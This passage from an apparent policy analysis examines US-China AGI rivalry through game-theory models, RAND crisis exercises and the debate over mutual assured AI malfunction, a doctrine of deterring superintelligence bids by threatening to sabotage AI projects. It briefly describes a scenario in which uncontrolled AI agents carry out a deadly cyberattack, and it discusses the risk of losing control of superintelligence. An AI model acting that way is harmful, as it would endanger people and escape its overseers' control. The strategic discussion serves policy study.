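The left side is the lasting loss from turning a careful race into a dangerous one, and the right side is what a country that cheats gains before its rival responds. Suppose c is 10, C is 5, D is 4 and F is 6, with the other values as before. The two sides are then equal when p is 0.5. If each round is a year and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving that year, the loss is 19 and the gain is 3.8, so both countries keep to the agreement. If they come to believe the chance is 60 percent, the loss falls to 10.7 and the gain rises to 12.8. The agreement breaks down even though neither country has become more hostile and the prizes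 are the same.

The model probably understates this problem. In the model, acceleration affects who is likely to develop AGI first but not how soon it arrives, because p is the same whatever the countries do. In reality, a country that accelerated would also leave its rival less time to punish it.

A grim trigger also depends on detecting cheating. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Sytsma and Alvin Moon model states that can comply, race openly or cheat covertly in each period before AGI arrives. Fear of a catastrophe deters some cheating because the cheating state expects to be harmed too. That fear does not deter a state that simply wants to reach AGI first, so stopping that state requires detection. They also find that verification becomes less effective as AGI seems to get closer. When little time remains for punishment, only arrangements that tie a state's position after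 AGI to its earlier conduct may still deter cheating.

### From sabotage to strikes

In Root's paper, the players have options other than moving faster. He begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation by both countries brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Sabotage is dominant only if the saboteur gains something from its rival's loss, such as markets or a strategic lead.

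The numbers below fit that description but are illustrative, not Root's. Each economy grows by 6 if neither country sabotages the other. Sabotage reduces the victim's growth by 3 and the saboteur's by 1. Each country's payoff is its growth plus its lead over the other, or minus the gap if it is behind. If the United States sabotages China and China does not respond, American growth is 5 and Chinese growth is 3. The American payoff is 5 + 2 = 7, and the Chinese payoff is 3 − 2 = 1.

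| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| United States sabotages | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

Sabotage raises each country's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so both choose it and each ends up with a payoff of 2. This result depends heavily on how much the countries care about being ahead. If they valued a point of lead at less than half a point of growth, neither would sabotage the other, and the dilemma would disappear.

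It would also disappear if sabotage did less than 2 points of damage instead of 3, which is a serious possibility if Mazarr and Mueller are right to doubt what conventional and covert attacks could achieve. Governments might then try sabotage and find it was not worthwhile. But a government that overestimated the damage it could do would still have a reason to start.

Root then adds wonder weapons and finds that they strengthen the incentive to compete. Suppose that a country that sabotages while its rival does not also improves its chance of getting such a weapon, and that this improved chance adds 5 to its payoff and takes 5 from its rival's. The saboteur's payoff rises from 7 to 12, and the victim's falls from 1 to −4. The gain from sabotage is now 6 instead of 1. A sanction that cost the saboteur 2 would have prevented sabotage in the original game, but it is now too small.

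Repeated play makes matters worse in Root's analysis, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that it can support restraint. In their sabotage example, cooperation under a grim trigger would hold if the game had at least a 20 percent chance of continuing after each round. Adding the wonder weapon would raise that threshold to 60 percent. Root's result would follow if an early lead carried over into later rounds, as it does in Sytsma's economic model, or if one successful attack left the victim too weak to retaliate. A country cannot deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate later if both sides expect it to be unable to do so.

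Root next adds the possibility of preemptive strikes, which also increases instability. A country may then attack because it wants the gains or because it fears being hit first, and these motives reinforce each other. Suppose that a successful strike gives the attacker 14, peace gives each country 6, being struck gives the victim −100, and striking first prevents the other side's attack. A country certain that its rival will not strike gains 8 by attacking rather than waiting. If it sees a 10 percent chance of being struck, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6, and the gain from attacking rises to 18.6.

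This calculation leaves out nuclear retaliation, which would change it greatly. If a country counts retaliation as a loss of 1,000, a 0.8 percent chance of it cancels the gain of 8. The country that fears being struck would prefer to wait only if the chance exceeded about 1.9 percent. In the abstract, Root compares the emergence of AGI with the development of nuclear weapons but does not say whether the payoff for a strike includes nuclear retaliation. A payoff that excludes it would suit an attack on a country without nuclear weapons. For the United States and China, it would apply only if the attacker could disarm its victim or the victim chose not to use its nuclear weapons.

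In the last extension, by contrast, Root adds risks that accumulate, including misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. A risk that looks tolerable in one year can become large over time. For example, a 2 percent annual chance of catastrophe becomes about 18 percent over ten years and 33 percent over twenty.

If both countries in the matrix with wonder weapons suffer an extra loss whenever either chooses sabotage, cooperation becomes an equilibrium once that loss exceeds 6. With a loss of 8, for instance, a country that sabotages alone gets 4, which is less than the 6 it gets when both cooperate. Mutual sabotage also remains an equilibrium, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues, because a country whose rival sabotages gets −6 if it also sabotages and −12 if it does not.

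Catastrophic risk encourages cooperation only to the extent that cooperation reduces it. If two countries stopped sabotaging each other and built AGI faster as a result, the danger might increase, while sabotage that delayed an unsafe system might reduce it. A model therefore has to assign the shared loss to the policies that cause it.

### Who chose the payoffs

Neither government set the payoffs in these models. Abraham and colleagues describe their model as mathematically neutral. It is neutral in that people who disagree about AGI can insert their own values, and they do not estimate which values are right. They cite estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but that total is little help in estimating A − B, the difference between coming first and coming second, because a technology could be worth trillions to both countries and still give the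 first one only a small advantage.

Fearon argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that nuclear weapons would still let the loser resist coercion. If so, B is higher than it would be if the winner could dictate terms. In the worked example, raising B from 20 to more than 60 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, even if the danger of acceleration stays the same. If copying AGI were so easy that B exceeded A, the baseline pace would be the dominant strategy, and each country would prefer to wait for the other. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second-mover advantage is plausible and would change the game.

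The arrangement of the costs is a choice as well. The model adds no catastrophic cost when both countries develop AGI at the baseline pace, and the full cost when even one accelerates. Abraham and colleagues note that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. This change could matter a good deal. Suppose that one accelerating country creates a cost of 10 and two create a cost of 35, with the other values as before:

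| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 70, 30 | 25, 25 |

Each country now wants to accelerate if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other accelerates. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic within their original model, but it arises easily once the risk grows with the number of racers. Chicken is more dangerous in one respect, because a government can win by convincing its rival that it will not slow down, and both may commit to this before either realises that the other has.

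In the paper's model, countries cannot choose to attack each other. War is included only as part of c, which the countries incur when AGI arrives after at least one has accelerated. A preventive attack would come before AGI arrived and might stop it from arriving at all. The model can therefore help explain why states race, but not when a losing state would attack instead. It also does not distinguish nuclear war from other disasters. The paper mentions nuclear arms control as an example of rivals recognising a shared danger.

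Both papers reduce the contest to two countries. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, and they list private firms and additional states among the actors that a fuller model should include. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the assumption of a single decision-maker as somewhat accurate for China but less accurate for the United States, where many independent companies make the key decisions. It predicts that Washington would take a more active role if China started sabotaging American projects, which would make the simplification more reasonable in a crisis than in ordinary competition.

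A government that cannot control its companies may promise restraint sincerely and still break the promise. Sytsma and Moon address part of this problem by adding an earlier stage to the game, in which each state decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. They conclude that a state that cannot see what its own industry is doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. Whether restraint is feasible depends on the country that has more to lose from transparency, so one willing government is not enough.

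Abraham and colleagues name several other possibilities that their model leaves out. Countries may act in sequence instead of at the same time, and one may expect to gain more from AGI or suffer less from an accident. A country's haste could cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows it down, in which case accelerating might not improve its chances. The sizes of the prize and the danger may be linked. AGI may become more likely each year as knowledge grows, or it may never arrive.

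Their assumption that both countries see the same benefits and risks matters especially for the danger of war. In the original example, if the United States puts c at 30 while China puts it at 10, China will accelerate whatever the United States does. If American leaders know this, they will accelerate too, although by their own estimate the race leaves them with 30 instead of the 60 they could have had. The same thing happens if both countries put c at 30 but each thinks the other puts it at 10.

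A mistake about the prize can have the same effect. With c at 30, two countries that correctly estimate A − B at 80 can sustain restraint. If one of them believes the difference is 160, the benefit of better odds appears to be 40, and it accelerates. Too much trust is also harmful, because a country that holds back while its rival speeds up gets 10 when it could have had 30. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress common knowledge, where each side knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on. They suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration until governments use common knowledge to build coordination.

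Verification could supply some of this knowledge, but Sytsma and Moon find that doubt can also keep states from setting it up. A state has less reason to make its own AI industry visible if it expects its rival to stay opaque, so both can stay opaque even if they would prefer restraint. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game with human players used to study how people form such beliefs.

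## What players did in RAND's crisis games

RAND's crisis games put people in roughly the position of a president's advisers and record how they reason. Such advisers would have to argue about what each country stands to gain or lose, probably with poor information and little time, whereas a mathematical model starts with those gains and losses already set. Most of the games belong to the Day After AGI series. Tsunami, a separate game, examines relations between states as they develop and deploy AGI.

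### How a Day After AGI exercise runs

RAND's crisis-game format predates its work on artificial general intelligence. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers had already used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation when they adapted the method to information warfare in 1995. The scenario for that version was a hypothetical conflict between Iran and the United States over a threat to Saudi Arabia. RAND ran it six times in five months and revised it along the way.

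*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AGI version works. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation, as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and RAND tells players to assume that politics, technology and foreign relations have otherwise changed little.

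The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on intelligence and public reports about the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss what the United States should try to achieve, and consider courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players advise the president again. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider their first response given what they have learned. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to find what could have prevented it or made it less severe.

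A notetaker records the issues on which the players' judgements depended, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, they thought it needed. The notes include needs that players only implied. RAND analysts who watched the exercise then compare the notes from every run of the same scenario. This procedure is better suited to explaining why players disagreed than to measuring how often they would choose force.

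According to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, by the time RAND published its first report in the series in October 2025.

### Two Moonshots

Of the scenarios, Two Moonshots deals most directly with a race between the United States and China. RAND ran it six times. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

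An official could not safely accept either claim, because the Chinese timetable assumed that AGI was achievable within a year and the American company was asking for help while announcing its breakthrough. Predd and colleagues report that players felt they had to judge both technical claims before advising the president. The players wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad well enough to judge such claims, and to have an established way of working with the companies that build it.

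Players debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. None of these measures is an attack, but if China's leaders already feared permanent inferiority, they could see the sharing of secret US government data with an AI company as an attempt to hasten it.

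The players also debated how a Chinese victory would endanger the United States. They wanted a way to assess quickly whether the first country to develop AGI would gain a durable advantage. Abraham and colleagues could leave the size of that advantage unspecified in their model, but the players had to give advice without knowing it.

According to Predd and colleagues, players' beliefs about first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but could undermine "strategic and crisis stability" between the two countries. Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first in a crisis. This is evidence for one step in the reasoning that leads to war. Among people who saw the same briefing, those with different beliefs about first-mover advantage also had different attitudes to dangerous measures. It does not prove that the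 belief caused the attitude, because a player who already favoured confrontation might also have been quicker to accept that AGI would be decisive.

Players also disagreed about whether China or AGI itself was the greater danger. Those who worried more about falling behind recommended accelerating American progress or countering China's, while those who worried more about the safety of AGI recommended seeking an entente with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantage. Someone who thoroughly distrusted Beijing could still prefer an agreement if they thought an uncontrollable AGI would be worse.

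The summary of the exercise does not mention any group recommending attacks on Chinese AI projects, though "countering" China's progress could mean anything from export controls to sabotage. It also does not mention nuclear threats or nuclear use. The closest reference is to strategic and crisis stability, terms strategists often use for the nuclear balance, but the summary does not specify which dangers the players had in mind.

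Two features of the exercise limit what can be learned from it about preventive war. First, the United States may already be ahead by the second turn, so players spend only part of the game representing a country that fears losing. The second turn is therefore more relevant to an attack by a leading country trying to preserve its monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the greater danger. Second, nobody plays China. RAND writes the scenario in advance, so a group that recommends an aggressive policy does not face an opponent who can retaliate, back down or misunderstand it.

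Cyber Surprise, a later scenario in the same series, puts China in the lead. American players then have more reason to consider stealing or disrupting China's model, because helping their own companies may not be enough to catch up.

### Deciding whether China is to blame

Players discussed military action more openly in the Robot Insurgency scenario, which opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody can tell who is responsible. Smith and colleagues report that players regarded an attack like this from China as an act of war, and thought it would call for an assertive response to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would instead need China's help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. Players doubted that the government could prepare to fight China and cooperate closely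 with it at the same time.

In the second turn, a week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. A government that had mobilised against China would have threatened the country whose help it now needed. This route to war differs from the one in which a laggard fears defeat because neither country has to be losing the race, but both routes require haste. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses, and they looked for measures useful whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

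RAND also used the method in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, in which China exploits American discontent about AI and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart quickly enough to respond. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the report, has argued elsewhere that attacks small enough to hide would have limited effects. But the games suggest that an attacker might be able to hide more if its target's own citizens were also angry about data centres.

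Neither account of the players' responses to China mentions nuclear threats. An act of war in the Taiwan Strait could become a nuclear crisis, but the scenario in the Robot Insurgency exercise changes before the players would have to deal with one.

### Tsunami and Breakwater

The Day After exercises focus on a few days or weeks of crisis, while Tsunami covers the development of AGI and its integration into whole societies. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) defines AGI as AI with capabilities equivalent to humans' in most or all domains. The game examines how national leaders might deal with AGI while facing economic, military and cultural problems.

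Tsunami therefore bears more on the problem of systemic shifts than on the wonder weapon. A rival might become less afraid of coming second if it saw the leader struggle to put AGI to use, or more afraid if the leader adapted faster than expected. Either reaction would be hard to see in a two-hour meeting about a single emergency.

The paper's abstract presents lessons about how nations might behave and about game design. It lists military challenges among the pressures on leaders but does not mention nuclear weapons or nuclear threats.

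Breakwater, a game RAND described in April 2026, deals with preventive action under uncertainty. It comes closest to the central decision in the formal models, where a government has to act on its beliefs about a rival's capabilities and intentions. Breakwater's players have to form those beliefs themselves, whereas the modellers can choose them and calculate the best response.

### The missing nuclear decisions

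RAND also makes games about using nuclear weapons. *Designing A Strange Game* (Worman, Frelinger and colleagues, 2023) describes one that RAND developed because interest in and knowledge of the nuclear threat had declined. Its players explore intra-war deterrence, or discouraging an enemy from escalating further after a war has begun.

A Day After AGI exercise could include a similar decision, though the published summary of Two Moonshots doesn't describe one. For example, a third turn could have China threaten to use nuclear weapons unless Washington stopped the American company's project. Players would have to decide whether the threat was credible, whether to pause the project, and whether pausing it would invite more threats. A version with a Chinese team could also test whether that team would make the threat.

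Players may have discussed nuclear threats even where a summary doesn't mention them, since a few pages leave out most of what people say in six meetings. These summaries don't show whether officials would threaten nuclear war over AGI.

### How much the games can show

The players may not reason as a president's cabinet would. Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50 places in the Robot Insurgency exercises went to current or former US government officials and 33 to analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Officials filled all 11 places in the fourth exercise but only six of the 39 in the first three. Societal Warfare's players included law students and academics as well as former federal officials.

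RAND chose many of the Robot Insurgency players because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and it found others through recommendations. Such people understand the subject, but they may take claims about AGI more seriously than the officials who would be in office during a real crisis. In Two Moonshots, players' advice depended on how seriously they took such claims, so inviting different players could have changed the balance of recommendations.

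Most of the evidence also comes from Americans. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the main exception among RAND's exercises, in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. These exercises broaden the range of players but provide little evidence of how leaders in Beijing would react to an American lead. Americans playing Chinese leaders would be an imperfect substitute, since they might reproduce American assumptions about China.

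The number of exercises matters too. Because players talk to each other and reach their views together, 13 people in one room are closer to one observation than to 13. Suppose that one group in ten would recommend a preventive strike. Six runs of the scenario would contain no such recommendation 53 percent of the time:

0.9^6 ≈ 0.53

Even six runs without a strike would be weak evidence that strikes were rare. Running other scenarios does not solve this, because a group that shows restraint after a cyberattack might behave differently when a rival seems about to build AGI. Runs of the same scenario also differ, because Smith and colleagues made small changes as they gained experience, including to the courses of action. They say that judgements about the best policy must wait for further analysis of enough runs.

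The scenario also supplies the crisis, so players have to accept that intelligence agencies have reported a Chinese moonshot. The options their fictional staffs prepare may distract them from other options.

Players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong. This could make them bolder than real officials, because they can recommend a risky policy without living with the results. It could also make them more cautious, since a player who wants to look responsible in front of colleagues doesn't face an angry public or an election. We can't tell from the games which effect is larger.

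Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue that the government is unlikely to settle its AGI policy in advance, because the possible effects are large and nobody knows what form they will take. They expect policy to develop through crises and particular incidents. On that view, officials should find out before a crisis what they would need to know and which plans they lack. The exercises are short so that RAND can repeat them with people from many backgrounds, who may notice different gaps.

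Games can also reveal problems that a planner working alone would miss. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) cites Thomas Schelling's remark that even a very intelligent person cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. The Robot Insurgency players' conflict over China is an example. Two officials working separately could write plans that each look sensible, one for retaliating against a Chinese cyberattack and the other for working with China against a rogue AI. The conflict might become apparent only when both plans were considered together before anyone knew who was responsible.

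One good discussion is enough to produce a discovery like that, and officials can check it without running another game. They can ask how long their agencies would take to attribute a cyberattack carried out by AI, or who in government could test a company's claim to have built AGI. But a few dozen volunteers in two-hour meetings cannot show how often a real cabinet would choose force.

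## The dispute over threatening attacks on AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping the peace through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project behind it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

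The argument starts with a rival that is about to build superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may then be able to dominate everyone else. A state that does nothing therefore risks its survival, so it can be expected to act. Promises would not reassure it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, notes that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that it would use superintelligence only peacefully.

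Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could keep inventing and fielding weapons faster than its rivals, and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They think the most plausible way to reach this position is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

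Those who favour threatening AI projects also think sabotage is feasible. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

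The possible responses range from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to arrange them in an escalation ladder, with mild steps first and clear signals about what would bring harsher ones. They also want governments to discuss their red lines, allow some verification, and avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If every state expected a bid for dominance to fail, none would have much reason to attempt one. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that MAIM will become the default as nations recognise the possibility.

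Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr published their reply, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, at RAND on 13 March 2025, six days after Hendrycks and his co-authors posted the expert version of their paper. Mazarr later restated the main objections in his essay on superintelligence and stability.

### No clear moment to attack

A state that threatens to attack must decide what would trigger an attack, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold. Superintelligence will not arrive on a particular day, and IAPS argues that the gap between American and Chinese capabilities is what counts. Reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. A government would therefore have to compare its own AI with a rival's secret work and decide how large a gap it could tolerate.

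Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as a red line. They accept that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague, but think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation by themselves. This is a better trigger than a level of intelligence because it refers to something a laboratory does. But laboratories may automate research gradually. One where AI did 95 percent of the research and people approved each major experiment would fall just outside the definition, though it might advance almost as fast.

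David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that better transparency would make earlier red lines possible. Whether that is enough time depends on how long detection takes. If a recursion lasts six months and a rival needs four to confirm it, only two remain to choose a response and carry it out, and moving gradually up an escalation ladder could easily take longer.

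They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems to want to test that threshold. This shows that a vague threat can deter, but the comparison with AI is imperfect. Everyone would notice the collapse of a power grid, so the uncertainty is about how much damage would trigger retaliation, whereas two governments might disagree about whether forbidden AI research had happened at all.

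The RAND authors also doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues that observing this progress is harder than MAIM's authors acknowledge. Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms if recursions were rare. Suppose that a rival has a 5 percent chance of running one in a given year. Analysts detect a real recursion 90 percent of the time, but also raise the alarm in 10 percent of the years without one:

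Correct alarm: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

False alarm: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

About two-thirds of the alarms would be false, so a state that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a project that had not crossed the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the danger to the race to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They are right that a frightened government could act on a false alarm even without such a doctrine. Their proposed remedies, which include location verification and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, would help. If inspections reduced the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, more than four in five alarms would be correct. But until such inspections exist, a public commitment to sabotage could make conflict more likely, because a government that ignored an alarm would make its next threat less credible.

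### Hundreds of targets

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He offers this as a reason to disbelieve the threat behind MAIM, not as a suggestion that either country should use nuclear weapons against AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer his point about the number of targets, although their description of enormous, exposed data centres suggests that they have fewer in mind.

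An attack meant to cripple a country's whole AI industry would have to hit a great many sites, while one meant to interrupt a single training run might only have to damage the few that host it. The effect also depends on how computing power is distributed among the sites. Suppose that a country has 200 data centres, that a conventional attack destroys 40 of them, and that research slows in proportion to the computing power lost. If all the sites are the same size, the country loses 20 percent of its computing power, and a year's work takes 15 months. If the 40 sites hold 80 percent of the computing power, the same work takes five years.

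The second result favours MAIM, but it leaves out how the victim would respond. A government that believed its survival was at stake could take over computers that serve ordinary customers and use them for research, and could spread its next project over more sites. The attacker would then need to strike again, against a prepared opponent.

Geography also makes the threat less believable from China than from the United States. American bombers and submarines can fire conventional missiles at targets deep inside China, though hitting hundreds of targets would mean a major war. China has far fewer ways to reach the American mainland with conventional weapons. If the United States stays ahead in AI, China will be the side that needs a credible threat, and Mazarr's claim is most convincing about a Chinese attack.

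Using nuclear weapons would solve the problem of reach, but the attack could hardly stay limited. Many data centres are close to cities, so a nuclear attack would kill many people. Hundreds of incoming warheads would also look like an attempt to destroy the victim's nuclear forces, and its leaders might retaliate before learning the real targets. Conventional warheads on long-range missiles could cause the same mistake, because radar cannot show whether a missile's warhead is nuclear.

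A state relying on MAIM could therefore find that none of its threats were both believable and strong enough. The escalation ladder works only if the rival gives way before the attacker runs out of acceptable steps. If covert sabotage and a few conventional strikes fail, the attacker has to accept the rival's progress or consider something much more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", but they don't say what those steps would be. They do not propose a nuclear strike or a nuclear ultimatum.

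### Whether cyber sabotage avoids the problem

A cyberattack does not require an intercontinental missile, so nobody would mistake it for incoming warheads. It could affect many data centres at once if they used the same software, or corrupt a training run so subtly that the developer wasted months on a faulty model. Having many targets is therefore much less of an obstacle, and Mazarr's claim about nuclear weapons does not rule out this kind of sabotage.

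A saboteur would have difficulty doing lasting damage to an AI project. Developers can keep copies of their code and models, and they may learn from an investigation how the saboteur got in, so each attack would probably need new methods. A threat to delay a project is also much weaker than a threat to end it.

Secrecy creates another problem. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage may deter a developer even if it could never identify the saboteur. That is a reasonable answer to critics who say MAIM needs a known culprit. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want saboteurs to use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A developer whose training run fails for no apparent reason may assume it has an ordinary bug and miss the warning. To make the warning clear, the saboteur would have to reveal something about its role,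 which would give the victim someone to retaliate against.

Cyber sabotage could also lead to nuclear war, as the generals' warning about critical infrastructure suggests. Attackers who could not get into a well-defended data centre might shut down the grid that powers it, which would also cut off homes and hospitals. The attackers might see this as a limited action against one AI project, but the victim might see it as the kind of attack it had threatened to answer with nuclear weapons.

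Blocking the supply of hardware has similar dangers. The United States can restrict exports to China with help from its allies. China's most direct way to cut off American companies would be to blockade or attack Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. That would be a far larger confrontation than what people usually mean by "sabotage".

### Why a rival might not stop

Even a believable threat might fail. Rehman and colleagues argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the work voluntarily or a rival destroys it. It may therefore have little to gain from giving in. Suppose V is the value of superintelligence to the state, K is the cost of trying to build it, and q is the chance that sabotage will stop the attempt. Trying is worthwhile if

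(1 − q) × V > K

If V is 100, K is 5 and q is 0.9, the left side is 10, so the state goes ahead even though it expects sabotage to succeed nine times out of ten.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, and might choose less risky methods if states tied their harshest threats to recursion. Hardening the project and refusing to negotiate would also reveal the rival's intentions. In the example, protection that raised K from 5 to 12 would make the attempt unattractive. But the same protection would presumably make sabotage less likely to work. If q fell to 0.8, the left side would rise to 20 and the attempt would be worthwhile again.

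The reply is stronger if a state that defies a threat would lose more than its project. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* describes how a Chinese threat might lead to a settlement. The United States could keep racing and risk military strikes, or it could negotiate an agreement with China that both countries develop AI more slowly. Because war would be so harmful, the agreement would be the better choice. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe deterrence as a path to cooperation, since wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it. The prospect of war would overcome the objection that a state loses as much by surrendering as by being defeated, but only if the United States believed that China would fight.

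Mazarr adds that a state might win the race before anyone attacked, then use its superintelligence to prevent an attack. A state that expected this would have reason to hurry and to hide its work. If a recursion took months or years, as has been argued in response, the danger would be smaller, provided that rivals noticed the recursion early.

*Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies a general test for deterrence that draws partly on Mazarr's earlier work. The test requires the deterring state to communicate a clear red line and credibly commit to imposing consequences if a rival crosses it. MIRI finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja would reject the demand for a precise line, but they still need the rival to believe that crossing it would have serious consequences.

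### The comparison with mutual assured destruction

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, by making the first strike a standing policy. A government that is sure it could retaliate after an attack can wait when it receives a doubtful warning, but under MAIM a government that waits may lose its only chance to act.

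In a passage that Mazarr quotes, the RAND reply describes a scenario in which each side watches the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia". It warns of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which misreading the evidence could start a war. This is the reply's most serious objection, because more effective sabotage would not remove it. It would make the threat more credible, but it would also give each side more reason to fear being attacked first.

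The contrast with MAD is only partial. Mazarr acknowledges that both superpowers experimented with weapons suited to a first strike. MAD also depended on a kind of vulnerability, and in 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Hendrycks and Khoja's advice against heavily fortifying AI projects partly resembles that treaty, but the treaty preserved each side's ability to retaliate, whereas leaving data centres exposed preserves each side's ability to attack first.

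Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAD relies on retaliation and MAIM on preemption. They call the parallel a teaching device and say their case depends on the particular features of AI. MAD survived even though conditions often did not fully match its assumptions, and MAIM would have to last only until states could agree on something easier to verify. This answers the objection that MAIM fails merely because it lacks a secure second strike or reliable attribution, but not Mazarr's concern about pressure to act early. The people who proposed MAIM had also used MAD's stability, in TIME, to suggest that a similar stability might follow for AI.

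Hendrycks and Khoja compare mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The example shows that a state may attack a project it considers intolerable. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so its case provides little evidence that a conflict between the United States and China would stay limited.

The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say those words better describe an attempt to gain total dominance, and they regard sabotage as self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, as they did with MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. That may happen, but a country that saw its AI industry as legitimate would probably treat an attack on it as aggression, and its reaction would determine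 whether the conflict spread.

Much of the reply depends on the claim that critics blame MAIM for dangers that would exist without it. Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI or stealing their best models. If governments already expect superintelligence to bring sudden domination, rules about sabotage could be safer than improvisation. Mazarr rejects that premise because he expects gradual, uneven progress. He thinks a public threat to attack could create the fear it was supposed to control. Mazarr would rather make AI industries hard to disable, as would Frelinger and Mueller in a separate paper, while Hendrycks and Khoja want to keep them vulnerable.

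## RAND's proposals for making an attack less likely

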